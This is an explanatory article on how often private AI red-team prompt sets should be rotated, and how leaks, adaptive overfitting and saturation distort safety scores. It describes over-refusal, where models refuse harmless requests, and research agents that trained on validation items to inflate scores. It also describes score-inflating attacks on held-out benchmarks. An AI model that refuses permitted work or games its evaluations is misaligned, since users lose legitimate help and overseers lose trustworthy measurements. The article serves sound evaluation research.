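# How often to retire and replace private red-team prompts

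## What private red-team prompts measure and what retiring them changes

A red-team prompt is an input written to get an AI model to do something its developer's safety policy forbids, such as helping with a fraud or encouraging self-harm. Companies that develop large language models, and outside organisations that evaluate them, collect sets of these prompts and run them against each new model to measure how often it gives harmful help. Many of these sets are private, meaning that evaluators keep them from the public and from the people who train the model. Evaluators score models with the prompts in the active set and keep unused replacements in the reserve set. Retiring a prompt means no longer scoring with it, replacing it means putting a new one in its place, and rotating a set means doing both repeatedly.

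Keeping the same prompts lets an evaluator compare this year's model with last year's, but the set becomes less useful as prompts leak, developers tune against the results and models come to pass nearly all of it. Replacing the prompts addresses these problems, but the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. Suppose the same model responds safely to 95% of an old set and 88% of its replacement because the new prompts are harder. An evaluator who tested last year's model on the old set and this year's model on the new one could see the same drop. They would need linking, the statistical step that puts scores from different prompt sets on one scale, to tell whether the prompts were harder or the model was worse.

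### The life of a prompt

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how the non-profit association MLCommons built the prompt sets for its safety benchmark, AILuminate. MLCommons defined 12 hazard categories, such as nonviolent crimes, and hired three suppliers to write prompts for each. Suppliers wrote each prompt in the voice of either a naive user, who asks outright, or a user who knows a little about AI safety measures and words the request accordingly. They also recorded whether a language model helped write it. MLCommons checked the prompts for realism and variety, then drew at random from the pool to fill a practice set for developers and an official set for grading. Each set holds 12,000 prompts, 1,000 per category.

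During a test, software sends the prompt to the model and stores the response. A grader then decides whether the response breaks the policy. A response can describe in general how a fraud works and still pass, but it fails if it helps the user commit the fraud. People can do the grading, but they are slow and hard to keep consistent over thousands of responses, so MLCommons combines the verdicts of several language models and has people check a small share.

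Each verdict counts toward the safe-response rate, which is the share of prompts to which the model gives no forbidden help. The attack success rate is the share to which it does give forbidden help. The verdict on one fraud prompt changes the fraud category's rate by 0.1 percentage points and the overall rate by less than 0.01. AILuminate's top grade allows unsafe responses to at most 0.1% of prompts, or 12 out of 12,000.

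At rates that low, the grader's mistakes can outweigh the model's. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter that treats red-teaming as a measurement problem, gives the expected measured attack success rate as

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true rate, TPR is the share of unsafe responses that the grader catches, and FPR is the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. If α is 2%, TPR 95% and FPR 3%, the measured rate is 4.8%, and more than half of that consists of false alarms. MLCommons chose to miss as few unsafe responses as possible and accepted extra false alarms in return. It follows that a new grader can shift a score as much as new prompts can, and an evaluator who changes both at once will struggle to say which did it.

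### Why the set is private, and what a fixed set leaves out

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) withholds its attack prompts to reduce overfitting to the benchmark and to avoid spreading usable attacks. Overfitting is the reason relevant to retirement, because a developer who has the prompts can train on them. Google's safety guidance for developers warns that the results may then fail to represent any other queries.

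Private prompts can be kept secret to different degrees. MLCommons publishes a tenth of its practice set, shares the rest on request and keeps the official set confidential. It also withholds the details of its grader, because a developer could use a copy to filter the model's output and get a perfect score with a system that is not perfectly safe. Using a prompt always puts its secrecy at some risk. Evaluators call a prompt exposed when it, or a result that depends on it, reaches someone or something that can influence the model. Sending a prompt to a model on its developer's own servers counts as exposure.

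A fixed set also differs from live red-teaming, in which people attack a model directly and adjust each attempt to its answers. Live red-teaming finds failures that nobody had thought to specify. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter, however, the difficulty and coverage of the resulting prompts remain unknown until afterwards, so it suits finding new test items better than standardised measurement. A fixed set gives every model the same prompts, so evaluators can compare the scores. But fixed sets understate what an adapting attacker achieves. Ghosh and colleagues say that an expert who adapted to a specific model would get a substantially higher unsafe rate than their own benchmark does.

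### Three questions and the replacement policy each one favours

An evaluator may want to know how safe a model is now, whether it is safer than the last one, or whether a fixed failure has returned. Each of these questions calls for different treatment of old prompts.

To learn how safe a model is now, the evaluator treats the prompts as a sample of all the similar harmful requests users might make. The sample is informative only if the developer has not fitted the model to it, which favours replacing prompts often.

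To learn whether a model is safer than its predecessor, the evaluator does better to keep the prompts. Survey statisticians worked this out for households and soil plots. Kolenikov and Angeles (2006), in *On Reuse of Clusters in Repeated Studies*, consider two simple surveys of n units each, with a share π of the units in both. The variance of the estimated change is

2S²(1 − πρ)/n,

where S² is the variance between units and ρ is the correlation between a unit's first and second results. When ρ is positive, the variance is smallest when every unit stays. Applied to an invented case of 400 prompts, two models that each respond safely about 90% of the time and a correlation of 0.8, the formula gives the difference between the models a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points if the evaluator keeps all the prompts, 1.6 if half are new and 2.1 if all are new. A real improvement of three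 points would be plain in the unchanged set and easy to miss with entirely new prompts. The gain comes from prompts that are hard for both models: if they stay, their difficulty cancels out of the comparison.

The formula covers only sampling error. Kolenikov and Angeles give two other reasons to bring in new units anyway. The population may have changed, and people who answer the same survey repeatedly may start to answer differently. Both problems have counterparts in red-teaming, where new forms of misuse appear and developers act on the results of earlier tests. The second is worse here than in most surveys because developers have a commercial interest in the score. The usual compromise is partial replacement. *Repeated sample surveys for monitoring population parameters*, a chapter of a sampling textbook, explains that keeping some units and replacing others can give a more precise estimate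 of the current level than replacing all or none, because earlier results on the retained units improve the latest estimate. Anchor prompts, which an evaluator keeps in both the old and new versions of a set, help only as long as exposure has not distorted their results.

To check whether a repaired failure has returned, an evaluator needs the prompts that originally exposed it. These prompts form a regression set. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide to testing AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, describes how tests with high pass rates can "graduate" to a suite that runs continuously. A pass rate near 100% is normal for such a suite, and a drop signals a regression. A regression prompt therefore doesn't need to be retired because the model always passes it or because developers have seen it, since they probably used it to make the repair. A pass shows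 only that the failure has not returned for the original wording, and the model might still fail on a rewording. When a prompt is retired from the active set, it can move to the regression set if it once exposed a failure.

### Contamination, adaptive overfitting and saturation

Contamination is the presence of test prompts, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Suppose a model responds safely to 80% of a private set of 500 prompts. A contractor posts 50 of them in a public code repository, and the developer's web crawler collects them along with discussion of how a model should respond. The next model responds safely to all 50 and to 80% of the other 450. The score rises to 82%, but the new model behaves no differently from the old one on requests outside the leaked 50.

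Adaptive overfitting is a gain on one test set that does not carry over to new prompts of the same kind, caused by repeatedly choosing models by their scores on that set. It can happen even if no prompts leak and the developer sees only the scores. Suppose a developer has 20 candidate versions of a model, each of which would respond safely to 90% of prompts of this kind in the long run. On a particular set of 400 prompts, chance spreads their scores with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the candidates' chance errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 93% on average. The developer releases that version, but it still scores about 90% on new prompts. How quickly such reuse makes a hidden set unreliable can be analyzed mathematically.

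Saturation occurs when models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Suppose an evaluator runs 200 prompts, never shown to anyone, once on each of two models on a sealed machine. One model responds safely to 199 and the other to 198. The half-point gap is smaller than its standard error of about 0.9 points. On harder requests the same models might score 90% and 70%, but that difference would not be visible in these results. The prompts had become too easy without any leak or tuning, so tighter secrecy would not have helped.

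Saturation is common. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language-model benchmarks and rated 29 as highly or very highly saturated. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the statistical noise in that gap, and a benchmark counts as highly saturated when the gap is less than about 0.6 standard errors. The count depends heavily on how they estimate the noise. They treat a test of n items as if it had only √n, which makes large tests look more saturated. When they used the full n, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, though their ranking hardly changed. They also found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks. The sample included only four private ones, so this is weak evidence that privacy fails to delay saturation, but it gives no support to the hope that privacy prevents it.

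Safety tests show the same pattern. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, audited HELM Safety, a public suite of several safety datasets. On three of its four sets of harmful prompts, almost every model passed almost every prompt, and the mean pass rate was between 0.92 and 0.94. On the fourth, HarmBench, the mean was 0.67. The prompts are public, so contamination may have contributed to the high pass rates. The suite's single overall score averages across the sets, so it doesn't show which ones still separate models. An evaluator who watches only that score may spend years using prompts that no longer separate models, or may discard useful prompts along with them.

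The audit also found that HarmBench's score combines several tendencies. A statistical model with separate scales for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text predicted unseen results better than any single scale. Replacement prompts therefore have to preserve the mix of types, or the average score will shift even when no model has changed.

Saturation can be the desired result in safety testing. If the prompts were a fair sample of the requests that matter, near-perfect scores may mean that models have learned to handle those requests, as Akhtar and colleagues point out.

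### A test whose right answers everyone knows

Unlike a mathematics exam, a refusal test keeps only its questions secret. Everyone knows that the right response to a harmful prompt is to withhold the forbidden help, so a model that refuses everything or returns a blank page scores 100%. As Maple and colleagues remark, "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". A developer who learned the prompts could train the model to refuse them and similar requests without changing the rest of its behaviour. AILuminate's rules forbid a version of this, in which a developer studies the topics in the hazard categories and tunes the model to refuse questions about them selectively, and the penalty can be a permanent ban.

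Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, and it tends to rise with the safety score. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.836 between over-refusal and safety score across models. The clearest case is the Qwen 3.5 family, which scored 98–99% on safety but answered only 78–84% of benign prompts. A rise in the safe-response rate may therefore reflect better judgement about harm or just more refusing. Anthropic's general rule for test design is that "one-sided evals create one-sided optimization."

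The remedy is a paired over-refusal set, made of harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 groups of three prompts based on biological research tasks. The prompts in each group have the same framing and differ only in the biological target, which is benign, borderline or dual-use (open to both legitimate and harmful purposes). Across 19 models, the overall refusal rate ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. *RefusalBench* also scores each model on Youden's J, in effect its refusal rate on risky prompts minus its refusal rate on benign ones, so a model that always refuses gets zero. Grok 4.20 ranked first on J, at 0.787, but only seventh on overall refusal. Claude Opus 4.7 had a J 65% lower than earlier versions, with no improvement in detecting dual-use requests. A test made only of harmful prompts would have shown little of that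 decline.

Harmless prompts need the same care as harmful ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) warns that a model that looks well calibrated on one over-refusal test may refuse heavily on another. Replacing the harmless prompts therefore breaks comparisons over time, just as replacing the harmful ones does. Harmless prompts can also leak, and a developer could train a model to answer exactly those prompts. An evaluator who retires a harmful prompt should normally retire its harmless partner too, because a pair with only one new prompt no longer tests whether the model can tell the two apart.

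## How repeated scoring wears out a hidden test set

An evaluator can keep every prompt secret and still wear out a private set, because the developer uses each reported score to decide what to try next. Statisticians study this problem as adaptive data analysis. They treat a test set as a sample from a larger population and work out how much results on the two can differ when an analyst chooses each new test after seeing the earlier results. In red-teaming, the population is all the prompts the evaluator could equally well have drawn. The error of a score is the difference between a model's safe-response rate on the private set and on that population.

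### Models finished before the first score arrives

Suppose an evaluator draws n prompts independently and at random, then tests one model that the developer had already finished. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, guarantees that the error is at most

√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

with probability at least 1 − δ. The evaluator chooses δ, the risk of being wrong. With δ = 0.05, the bound is 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 prompts and 1.2 points for 12,000, the size of AILuminate's official set. Halving the error takes four times as many prompts.

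The bound is cautious because it allows for a model that responds safely half the time, which is when scores vary most by chance. For a model that responds safely about 90% of the time, the usual 95% margin on 1,000 prompts is about 1.9 points. But the bound also assumes the prompts are independent. If a supplier made 1,000 prompts by rewording 100 ideas ten times each, the set may carry little more information than 100 prompts, for which the bound is 14 points.

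Now suppose the developer finishes k models before seeing any score. The chance that at least one of the k scores is badly off is at most k times the chance for a single score, so the evaluator has to replace δ with δ/k. The bound becomes

√(ln(2k/δ)/(2n)).

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) starts from this result in its study of scoring in machine-learning competitions. The bound depends on the logarithm of k, the number of models, so it rises slowly as more models are scored. On 1,000 prompts, it is 5.8 points for 20 models and 7.3 points for 1,000 models.

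### Models chosen after seeing earlier scores

That reasoning holds only if all the models existed before anyone saw a result. A developer who reads a score and then changes the model breaks this condition, because the new model depends on the hidden prompts through the score. In the worst case, the error then grows in proportion to √(k/n).

Blum and Hardt describe a construction that reaches this worst case. Entrants in a competition answer n yes-or-no questions, and the organiser, who holds the answer key, tells them what share they got right. An entrant who knows nothing about the subject can proceed as follows:

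1. Submit k lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that got at least half the answers right.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept lists give.

Suppose an entrant submits 400 random lists of answers to 1,000 questions. Each list gets about 500 answers right, give or take 16. The entrant keeps the roughly 200 lists that do better than half. These average about 513 right answers, so each has a 51.3% chance of being right on any one question. The majority answer among them is right on about 64% of the questions, but on new questions the entrant would still get 50%. The final score is therefore about 14 points too high, twice the 7 points that the formula allows for 401 models fixed in advance, although only the last submission used the scores. In general, with n questions and k lists, each kept list has an advantage of order 1/√n, and voting multiplies it by a factor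 of order √k. Hardt and Recht (2021), in the machine-learning textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, point out that the guarantee becomes worthless once the number of submissions reaches the number of test items.

Ordinary data analysis can produce the same effect without any intent to cheat. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 variables of pure noise and labels assigned by coin flip. The analyst kept the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both the training data and a held-out set of 10,000 examples, then built a classifier from the votes of the 500 strongest. The classifier scored over 63% on the held-out set, although no method could have a true accuracy above 50%. The score was inflated because the analyst had used the held-out set both to pick the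 variables and to grade the result.

### What carries over to refusal tests

In a refusal test, the evaluator hides the prompts and which of them the model fails. There is no secret answer key, so a developer gains nothing by submitting random answers. A model that refuses everything would score just as well on new prompts, so its safe-response rate is accurate.

A variant of the majority vote still works. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, take two existing language models and write random rules that send each question to one or the other. They submit the combinations, keep the rules that scored well and let those rules vote on where to send each question. The resulting system exploits chance patterns in which questions each model fails. They tried this on benchmarks of general ability, but it requires only two models that fail on different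 items, so it could also inflate a safe-response rate, though a developer would have little honest reason to build such a system.

Much more commonly, developers repair the failures that an evaluator reports. Suppose a model responds safely to 900 of 1,000 private prompts, and the developer receives the 100 failures and trains the model until it passes all of them. If the repair works only for those wordings, the score rises to 100% while the rate on new prompts stays at 90%, so the score is 10 points too high after a single report. If the repair also fixes half of the failures on new prompts, the true rate is 95% and the error is 5 points. A developer who sees only scores and picks the best of 20 equally safe candidates gains about 1.8 points by luck on a set of this size. The error can therefore depend more on which failures the developer sees, and how narrowly the repairs fit them, than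 on the number of evaluations.

The nearest experimental evidence comes from AI agents that do machine-learning research. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let agents develop models for eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling. When the agents saw only their scores on a validation set, those scores stayed close to the results on data that the agents never touched. In a separate test, agents received the validation items and were told to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data, often because the agents had trained on the validation items. The second test also used aggressive instructions and, for several tasks, smaller validation sets or deliberately wrong labels, so the comparison overstates the effect of access alone, and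 none of the tasks involved refusals.

### Counting the bits that reach the developer

A simple argument links the error to the amount of information in the reports. Suppose the developer's way of working is fixed before the evaluator draws the prompts, in the sense that a given series of reports would always lead to the same final model. If the reports contain b bits in total, there are at most 2^b possible series, and so at most 2^b models that the developer could end up with. Someone could in principle have listed all those models before the prompts existed. The formula for models fixed in advance therefore applies with k = 2^b, and the error is at most

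√((b ln 2 + ln(2/δ))/(2n)).

This is the description-length bound, which Dwork and colleagues introduced into the study of test reuse. Random choices during training do not affect the bound as long as they are independent of the private prompts.

A pass/fail report carries one bit of information. An exact score on 1,000 prompts can take 1,001 values, so it carries almost 10 bits, and an exact score on 12,000 prompts carries about 13.6. The table gives the bound after 20 evaluations, with δ = 0.05.

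| Content of each report | Bits in 20 reports | Error bound, 1,000 prompts | Error bound, 12,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 20 | 9.4 points | 2.7 points |
| One of five grades | 46 | 13 points | 3.9 points |
| Score to the nearest 0.1 point | about 200 | 27 points | 7.7 points |
| Exact score | about 200 for the smaller set, 271 for the larger | 27 points | 8.9 points |

Reporting only pass or fail on a small prompt set gives about the same guarantee as reporting exact scores on a set twelve times as large. An evaluator who cannot add more prompts can therefore get much of the same protection by reporting less detail.

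These worst-case figures assume a developer who extracts every bit of information from the reports and uses all of it to raise their score. Most developers don't do this, and *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little substantial overfitting in over one hundred competitions. Still, the bound can't be made much tighter for exact scores without further assumptions. Hardt and Recht show that the bound grows as √(k ln(n + 1)/n), only slightly faster than the error that the majority vote achieves.

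The count of bits revealed has to include everything the developer learns from the private set. A remark in a meeting about which of 12 hazard categories had the worst score adds at most 3.6 bits. A full table of exact scores for 12 categories, with 1,000 prompts in each, adds about 120 bits per evaluation. After 20 such tables, the bound on the error in the overall rate is 26 points, compared with 8.9 points if the developer sees only the overall score each time.

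Once the evaluator shows developers prompts or transcripts, the formula's bound is too loose to be useful. Even an anonymous list of which prompts passed carries one bit per prompt, and a single list raises the bound to 59 points whatever the size of the set. If the text of a 50-word prompt carries 300 bits, showing ten prompts from a set of 1,000 pushes the bound past 100 points. The actual error may be much smaller, since a developer who memorised ten prompts would directly gain at most one point. But the bound no longer rules anything out, so the evaluator would need evidence about what the developer did with the text. An evaluator who wants to give developers examples can avoid the problem by setting some prompts aside at random before testing and never counting them in the score.

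Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, count the information in the finished model instead of in the reports. They ask how long a description of the model an expert referee would need if the referee had been asleep since the test data was created. For refusals, "we added more examples of refused fraud requests" would be a short description, while a list of patches for particular wordings would be long. Their estimate can give a useful limit where the worst-case bound gives none, but it requires knowing how the developer built the model, and an outside evaluator often doesn't know that.

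### Thresholdout

If most reports contain nothing new, an evaluator can answer many questions and reveal few bits. Dwork and colleagues built a reusable holdout on this principle and called the procedure Thresholdout. It needs two sets of prompts from the same population, one that the developer may use freely and one that stays hidden. AILuminate's practice and official sets roughly fit that description. For a safety test the procedure would run as follows:

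1. The evaluator chooses a threshold, such as 4 points, and a budget B, which is the number of times the hidden set may correct the developer. The evaluator adds random noise to the threshold.
2. For each new model, the evaluator measures the safe-response rate on both sets and compares the gap with the threshold, adding fresh noise to the comparison.
3. If the gap is below the threshold, the evaluator returns the practice rate, which the developer could have worked out anyway.
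4. If the gap is above the threshold, the evaluator returns the hidden rate with some noise added, reduces B by one and draws new noise for the threshold.
5. When B reaches zero, the evaluator stops answering.

Thresholdout's noise comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without revealing any one person's data. Here the method protects individual prompts. Replacing one prompt in the hidden set barely changes the probability that Thresholdout returns any given series of answers, so the developer can't learn enough about particular prompts to fit a model to them.

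Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance τ of the true rate until the developer has overfitted to the practice set B times. For m models, the hidden set must have a size of order

(ln m/τ²) × min(B, √B),

leaving out some smaller logarithmic factors. The first part is what m models fixed in advance would need anyway. The additional cost depends mainly on how often the practice set misleads the developer, and hardly at all on how many models the developer tests. In the pure-noise experiment, Thresholdout removed the false 63% and gave a valid estimate.

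But the constants hidden by "of order" are very large. With B = 1, the published theorem requires about 4.5 million hidden prompts to guarantee answers within 5 points for 20 models at a 5% risk of failure. The description-length bound guarantees the same accuracy with about 43,000 prompts for exact scores, or 3,500 for pass/fail reports. Dwork and colleagues say that their theoretical settings are not meant for direct use, and their experiment used 10,000 held-out examples and looser settings. A safety team that copied the looser settings would have a method that worked in a simulation but isn't covered by the proof.

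Thresholdout suits a developer who wants routine confirmation that internal safety results hold up. The evaluator can use a one-sided version, which uses up the budget only when the practice rate is too high. But developers are supposed to learn from a practice set, and the more they train on its prompts, the sooner its rate diverges from the hidden set's rate and the budget runs out. The answers are also too coarse for the strictest safety standards. With a tolerance of 4 points, the evaluator can't tell whether a model meets the 0.1% limit for AILuminate's top grade.

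### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's Ladder needs only the hidden set. The evaluator keeps a record of the best published score and measures each new model's safe-response rate. If the new rate beats the record by more than a margin η, the evaluator rounds it to a multiple of η and publishes it as the new record. Otherwise the evaluator publishes the old record again.

A rate can rise by η at most about 1/η times before it reaches 100%. The developer therefore learns only when those few improvements came and what the new records were, and a long run of submissions carries little information. A smaller margin gives finer scores but permits more improvements. With the best compromise, the error in the record is of order

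(ln(kn)/n)^(1/3).

The Ladder's published error bound depends on the number of submissions k only through a logarithm, even when the developer adapts to every answer. However, the bound shrinks with the cube root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes roughly eight times as many prompts, compared with four times for models fixed in advance. For a set of 1,000 prompts, the Ladder's bound is tighter than the one for exact scores only after about 30 submissions, so it offers no improvement to an evaluator who expects 20.

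In practice the Ladder did better. Blum and Hardt ran the majority-vote construction against a leaderboard with 4,000 hidden labels. Exact scores soon became badly inflated, while the Ladder's stayed within the range expected from chance. They also replayed 1,785 submissions to a real photo-rating competition through the Ladder and got nearly the same ranking as the organisers, even though the Ladder withheld some of the scores.

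Bertran and colleagues tested a stricter version that tells the developer only whether a model beat the record. On all eight tasks, their research agents did as well as or slightly better with this single bit than with full scores. The evaluator can also cap the number of improvements in advance. With 20 submissions and at most four improvements, their formula gives 7.7 points for 1,000 prompts and 2.2 for 12,000, somewhat better than with 20 unrestricted pass/fail reports.

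The Ladder's main defect for a safety team is that it hides regressions. If the record is 97% and the next model scores 90%, the evaluator still reports 97%. That is acceptable in a competition, where only the best entry counts, but a safety test is partly meant to catch a worse model before release. A company could give the Ladder's score to the people who train the model and the full score to the people who decide on release. If they then block the model, the trainers learn that it scored badly, and the evaluator has to count that bit of information too.

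The margin, η, can also be too large. Hardt and Recht's setting comes to about 21 points with 1,000 prompts and 20 submissions, so no model could beat a record of 90%. Blum and Hardt's version sets the margin from the data. It would be about 0.7 points for two models that get different verdicts on 5% of the prompts, but Blum and Hardt describe the statistical test behind it as mainly heuristic. The guarantee also assumes one record per developer. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Several product teams that share what they learn from separate Ladders would have the same effect.

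### Category scores and accept/reject decisions

Safety evaluators usually report results by hazard category, which weakens the Ladder further. A model that sets no overall record may still be the best so far on fraud, or on some weighted mix of fraud and self-harm, so many more submissions release new information. Allouah and Duchi prove that if users can weight the criteria however they like, the required test size grows only with the logarithm of k when the number of criteria is fixed. Once the number of criteria reaches some multiple of ln k, the required size grows as √k. The theorem doesn't specify that multiple, so we can't use it to determine whether 12 categories are too many. The required size is much smaller if users compare models on one category at a time.

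In their experiments with the two-model combinations, Allouah and Duchi compared two attackers on four benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. One saw an overall score only when it set a new record. The other saw the score on each criterion for every submission that no earlier one had beaten on all criteria. The first attacker produced a false winner, ranked first on the reused items but not on held-out ones, in 49% of trials on average, and the second did so in 95%. These attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, far more than a safety evaluator would accept, and Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often the problem arises in ordinary development. The result still favours giving developers category scores less often than overall results.

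*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) restricts the feedback to accepting or rejecting a proposed change. Its method, REUSE, tests the new model and the current one on the same hidden items and counts only those where exactly one succeeds. If the new model is no better, it should succeed on at most half of these, so the evaluator can calculate the probability that its result is at least this good by luck. REUSE divides a total risk of error, such as 5%, among all the comparisons that could arise under any history of acceptances and rejections. At 5%, there is a 95% probability that every change it accepts is a real improvement.

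Sun and colleagues had a language model propose changes to a program that classifies forest cover, over 200 rounds and with 2,000 hidden examples. Accepting whichever candidate scored best led to 75 false improvements in 30 runs, nearly a fifth of all accepted changes. REUSE accepted no false improvements, and its final programs improved almost as much (7.02 points against 7.04) with about three accepted changes per run instead of 13. The experiment covers one classification task, and Sun and colleagues leave the control of safety measures to future work.

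A safety team could use REUSE to confirm that a new model is safer than the current one, though a rejection wouldn't show whether the new model was equally safe or much worse. The standard of proof also rises as the set is reused. Suppose two models get different verdicts on 50 of 1,000 prompts, the team tests one candidate at a time, and half of the 5% risk goes to the accept/reject test. The new model has to win at least 35 of those 50 prompts in the first comparison, and at least 46 in the twentieth if four earlier candidates were accepted. By then the set can no longer confirm smaller improvements, even if no prompt has ever leaked.

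## What replications of heavily used test sets found

In the worst case, a developer who sees 20 exact scores on a set of 1,000 prompts could get a score 27 points too high. Machine-learning researchers have reused some public test sets thousands of times, so if errors of that size were common, they should be easy to find. Starting in 2018, several groups looked for such errors by running existing models on new test items that resembled the old ones. Most of these studies cover images or mathematics, and none covers refusals.

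### New photographs for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of labelled photographs. Models have to sort the photographs into ten classes in CIFAR-10 and 1,000 in ImageNet. By 2018, researchers had been comparing models on the same test photographs for almost a decade. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, collected new CIFAR-10 photographs and found that a broad range of models were 4 to 10 percentage points less accurate on them than on the original test set.

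In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) extended the experiment to both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They built new test sets of 2,000 photographs for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources. They limited the ImageNet photographs to a period similar to the original's and gave label checkers the original instructions. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet set, but the models' ranking hardly changed.

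| Test | Model | Accuracy, old set | Accuracy, new set | Rank, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAugment PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 and 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 and 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 and 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 and 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 and 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 and 64 |

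A drop like this can come from chance, from adaptive overfitting to the old photographs, or from a difference between the old and new ones. With 10,000 photographs, chance explains about one point at most. To separate the other two causes, Recht and colleagues compared older models with newer ones. Newer models come from more rounds of tuning on the same test, so they should have lost more if tuning had inflated the scores, but they lost less. A gain of one point on the old set went with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were probably a little harder. They also noted that this comparison would miss any overfitting that had raised every model's score by the same amount.

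### When the new set is harder

Small decisions about which items to include can greatly change a score. For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues showed crowdworkers a class name and a grid of photographs and asked them to pick the ones that belonged. They built three correctly labeled test sets from the same pool. The first matched the original test set in how often workers picked its photographs, and average accuracy on it was 11.8 points lower than on the original. On photographs that at least 70% of workers had picked, accuracy was 3.2 points lower, and on the most frequently picked photographs it was 2.1 points higher. The choice of photographs moved the score by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the best neural network in the study and one of the worst.

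*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that even the matched set was harder than the original. Recht and colleagues had asked about ten workers about each photograph, so the share who picked it depended partly on chance. ImageNet's creators had already removed photographs that few people picked, but the new pool still contained many of them. A new photograph picked by eight of ten workers was therefore more likely to have reached that count by chance than an original photograph with the same count. As a result, matching on the measured shares let in less recognisable photographs.

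Engstrom and colleagues showed each photograph in both sets to 40 new workers. On average, the workers picked the original photographs 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%, although earlier measurements had put the new set slightly ahead. Correcting for this difference shrank the drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 3.6 ± 1.5. The correction also weakened part of Recht and colleagues' argument. A one-point gain on the old test now went with a gain of 1.01 ± 0.09 points on the new one, so newer models no longer clearly lost less accuracy than older ones. Adaptive overfitting would make newer models lose more, but they did not. The remaining 3.6 points could include some overfitting, differences between workers, or changes in how people judged the photographs.

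The same mistake could make a new red-team set too easy. Suppose an evaluator runs the old and new sets on the same frozen reference model, and the old prompts get forbidden help from it half the time. One in ten candidate replacements has a 50% success rate, and the rest have a 10% success rate. If the evaluator tries each candidate four times and keeps those that succeed exactly twice, more than half of the kept prompts will be the weaker kind. The new set will succeed about 28% of the time instead of 50%, so the reference model will look much safer than before. If the evaluator instead tries each candidate 20 times and keeps those that succeed exactly ten times, almost none of the kept prompts will be weak.

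### Test items held back from the start

Recht and colleagues noted that a cleaner experiment would use test items that the original creators set aside at random and kept hidden for years. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 1994, comes close. Its creators prepared 60,000 test digits but distributed only 10,000, and the others were lost. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) worked out how the creators had processed the original scans and used this to reconstruct the missing 50,000. To check the method, they also reconstructed the 10,000 public digits. A small neural network misclassified 0.82% of the official digits and 0.81% of the reconstructed ones, so the reconstruction had almost no effect on the error rate.

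The same network got 1.08% of the lost digits wrong. The best model's error rate rose from 0.24% to 0.32%, and a much simpler method that compares each digit with its nearest neighbours rose from 2.95% to 3.19%. These increases are all below half a percentage point, but across the tested methods, error rates rose by 8% to 43% of their original values. The order of the models was almost unchanged, and the best model on the public digits was still the best on the lost ones. The split was not perfectly random, as 4,999 of the public digits came from 48 employees of the US Census Bureau. Differences in handwriting may therefore account for some of the change.

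Yadav and Bottou attribute the stable order to testing every model on the same digits. In their example, one model gets 200 of 10,000 digits wrong and another gets 170 wrong. Only the first model is wrong on 40 digits, and only the second is wrong on ten. Researchers can conclude with 95% confidence that the second model is better, even if this is one of 4,545 such comparisons. But after only 50 experiments, the margin of error on the first model's error rate is half a percentage point, too wide to distinguish it from the second model's. Both figures depend on researchers having chosen the comparisons in advance. An evaluator who reuses a prompt set can likewise expect "model B is safer than model A" to stay reliable for longer than "model B gives forbidden help 1.7% of the time."

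Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, provides a larger body of evidence. It divides each test set into a public part, which it uses to score entries during the competition, and a private part, which decides the winner. The division is usually random, so the two parts should be equally hard. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions and one with more than 35,000. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average gap was within two points, and the public score was higher about as often as the private score. Five competitions had larger gaps. One of them had a non-random split, three had a public or private part of about 200 items or fewer, and one had data from only seven people.

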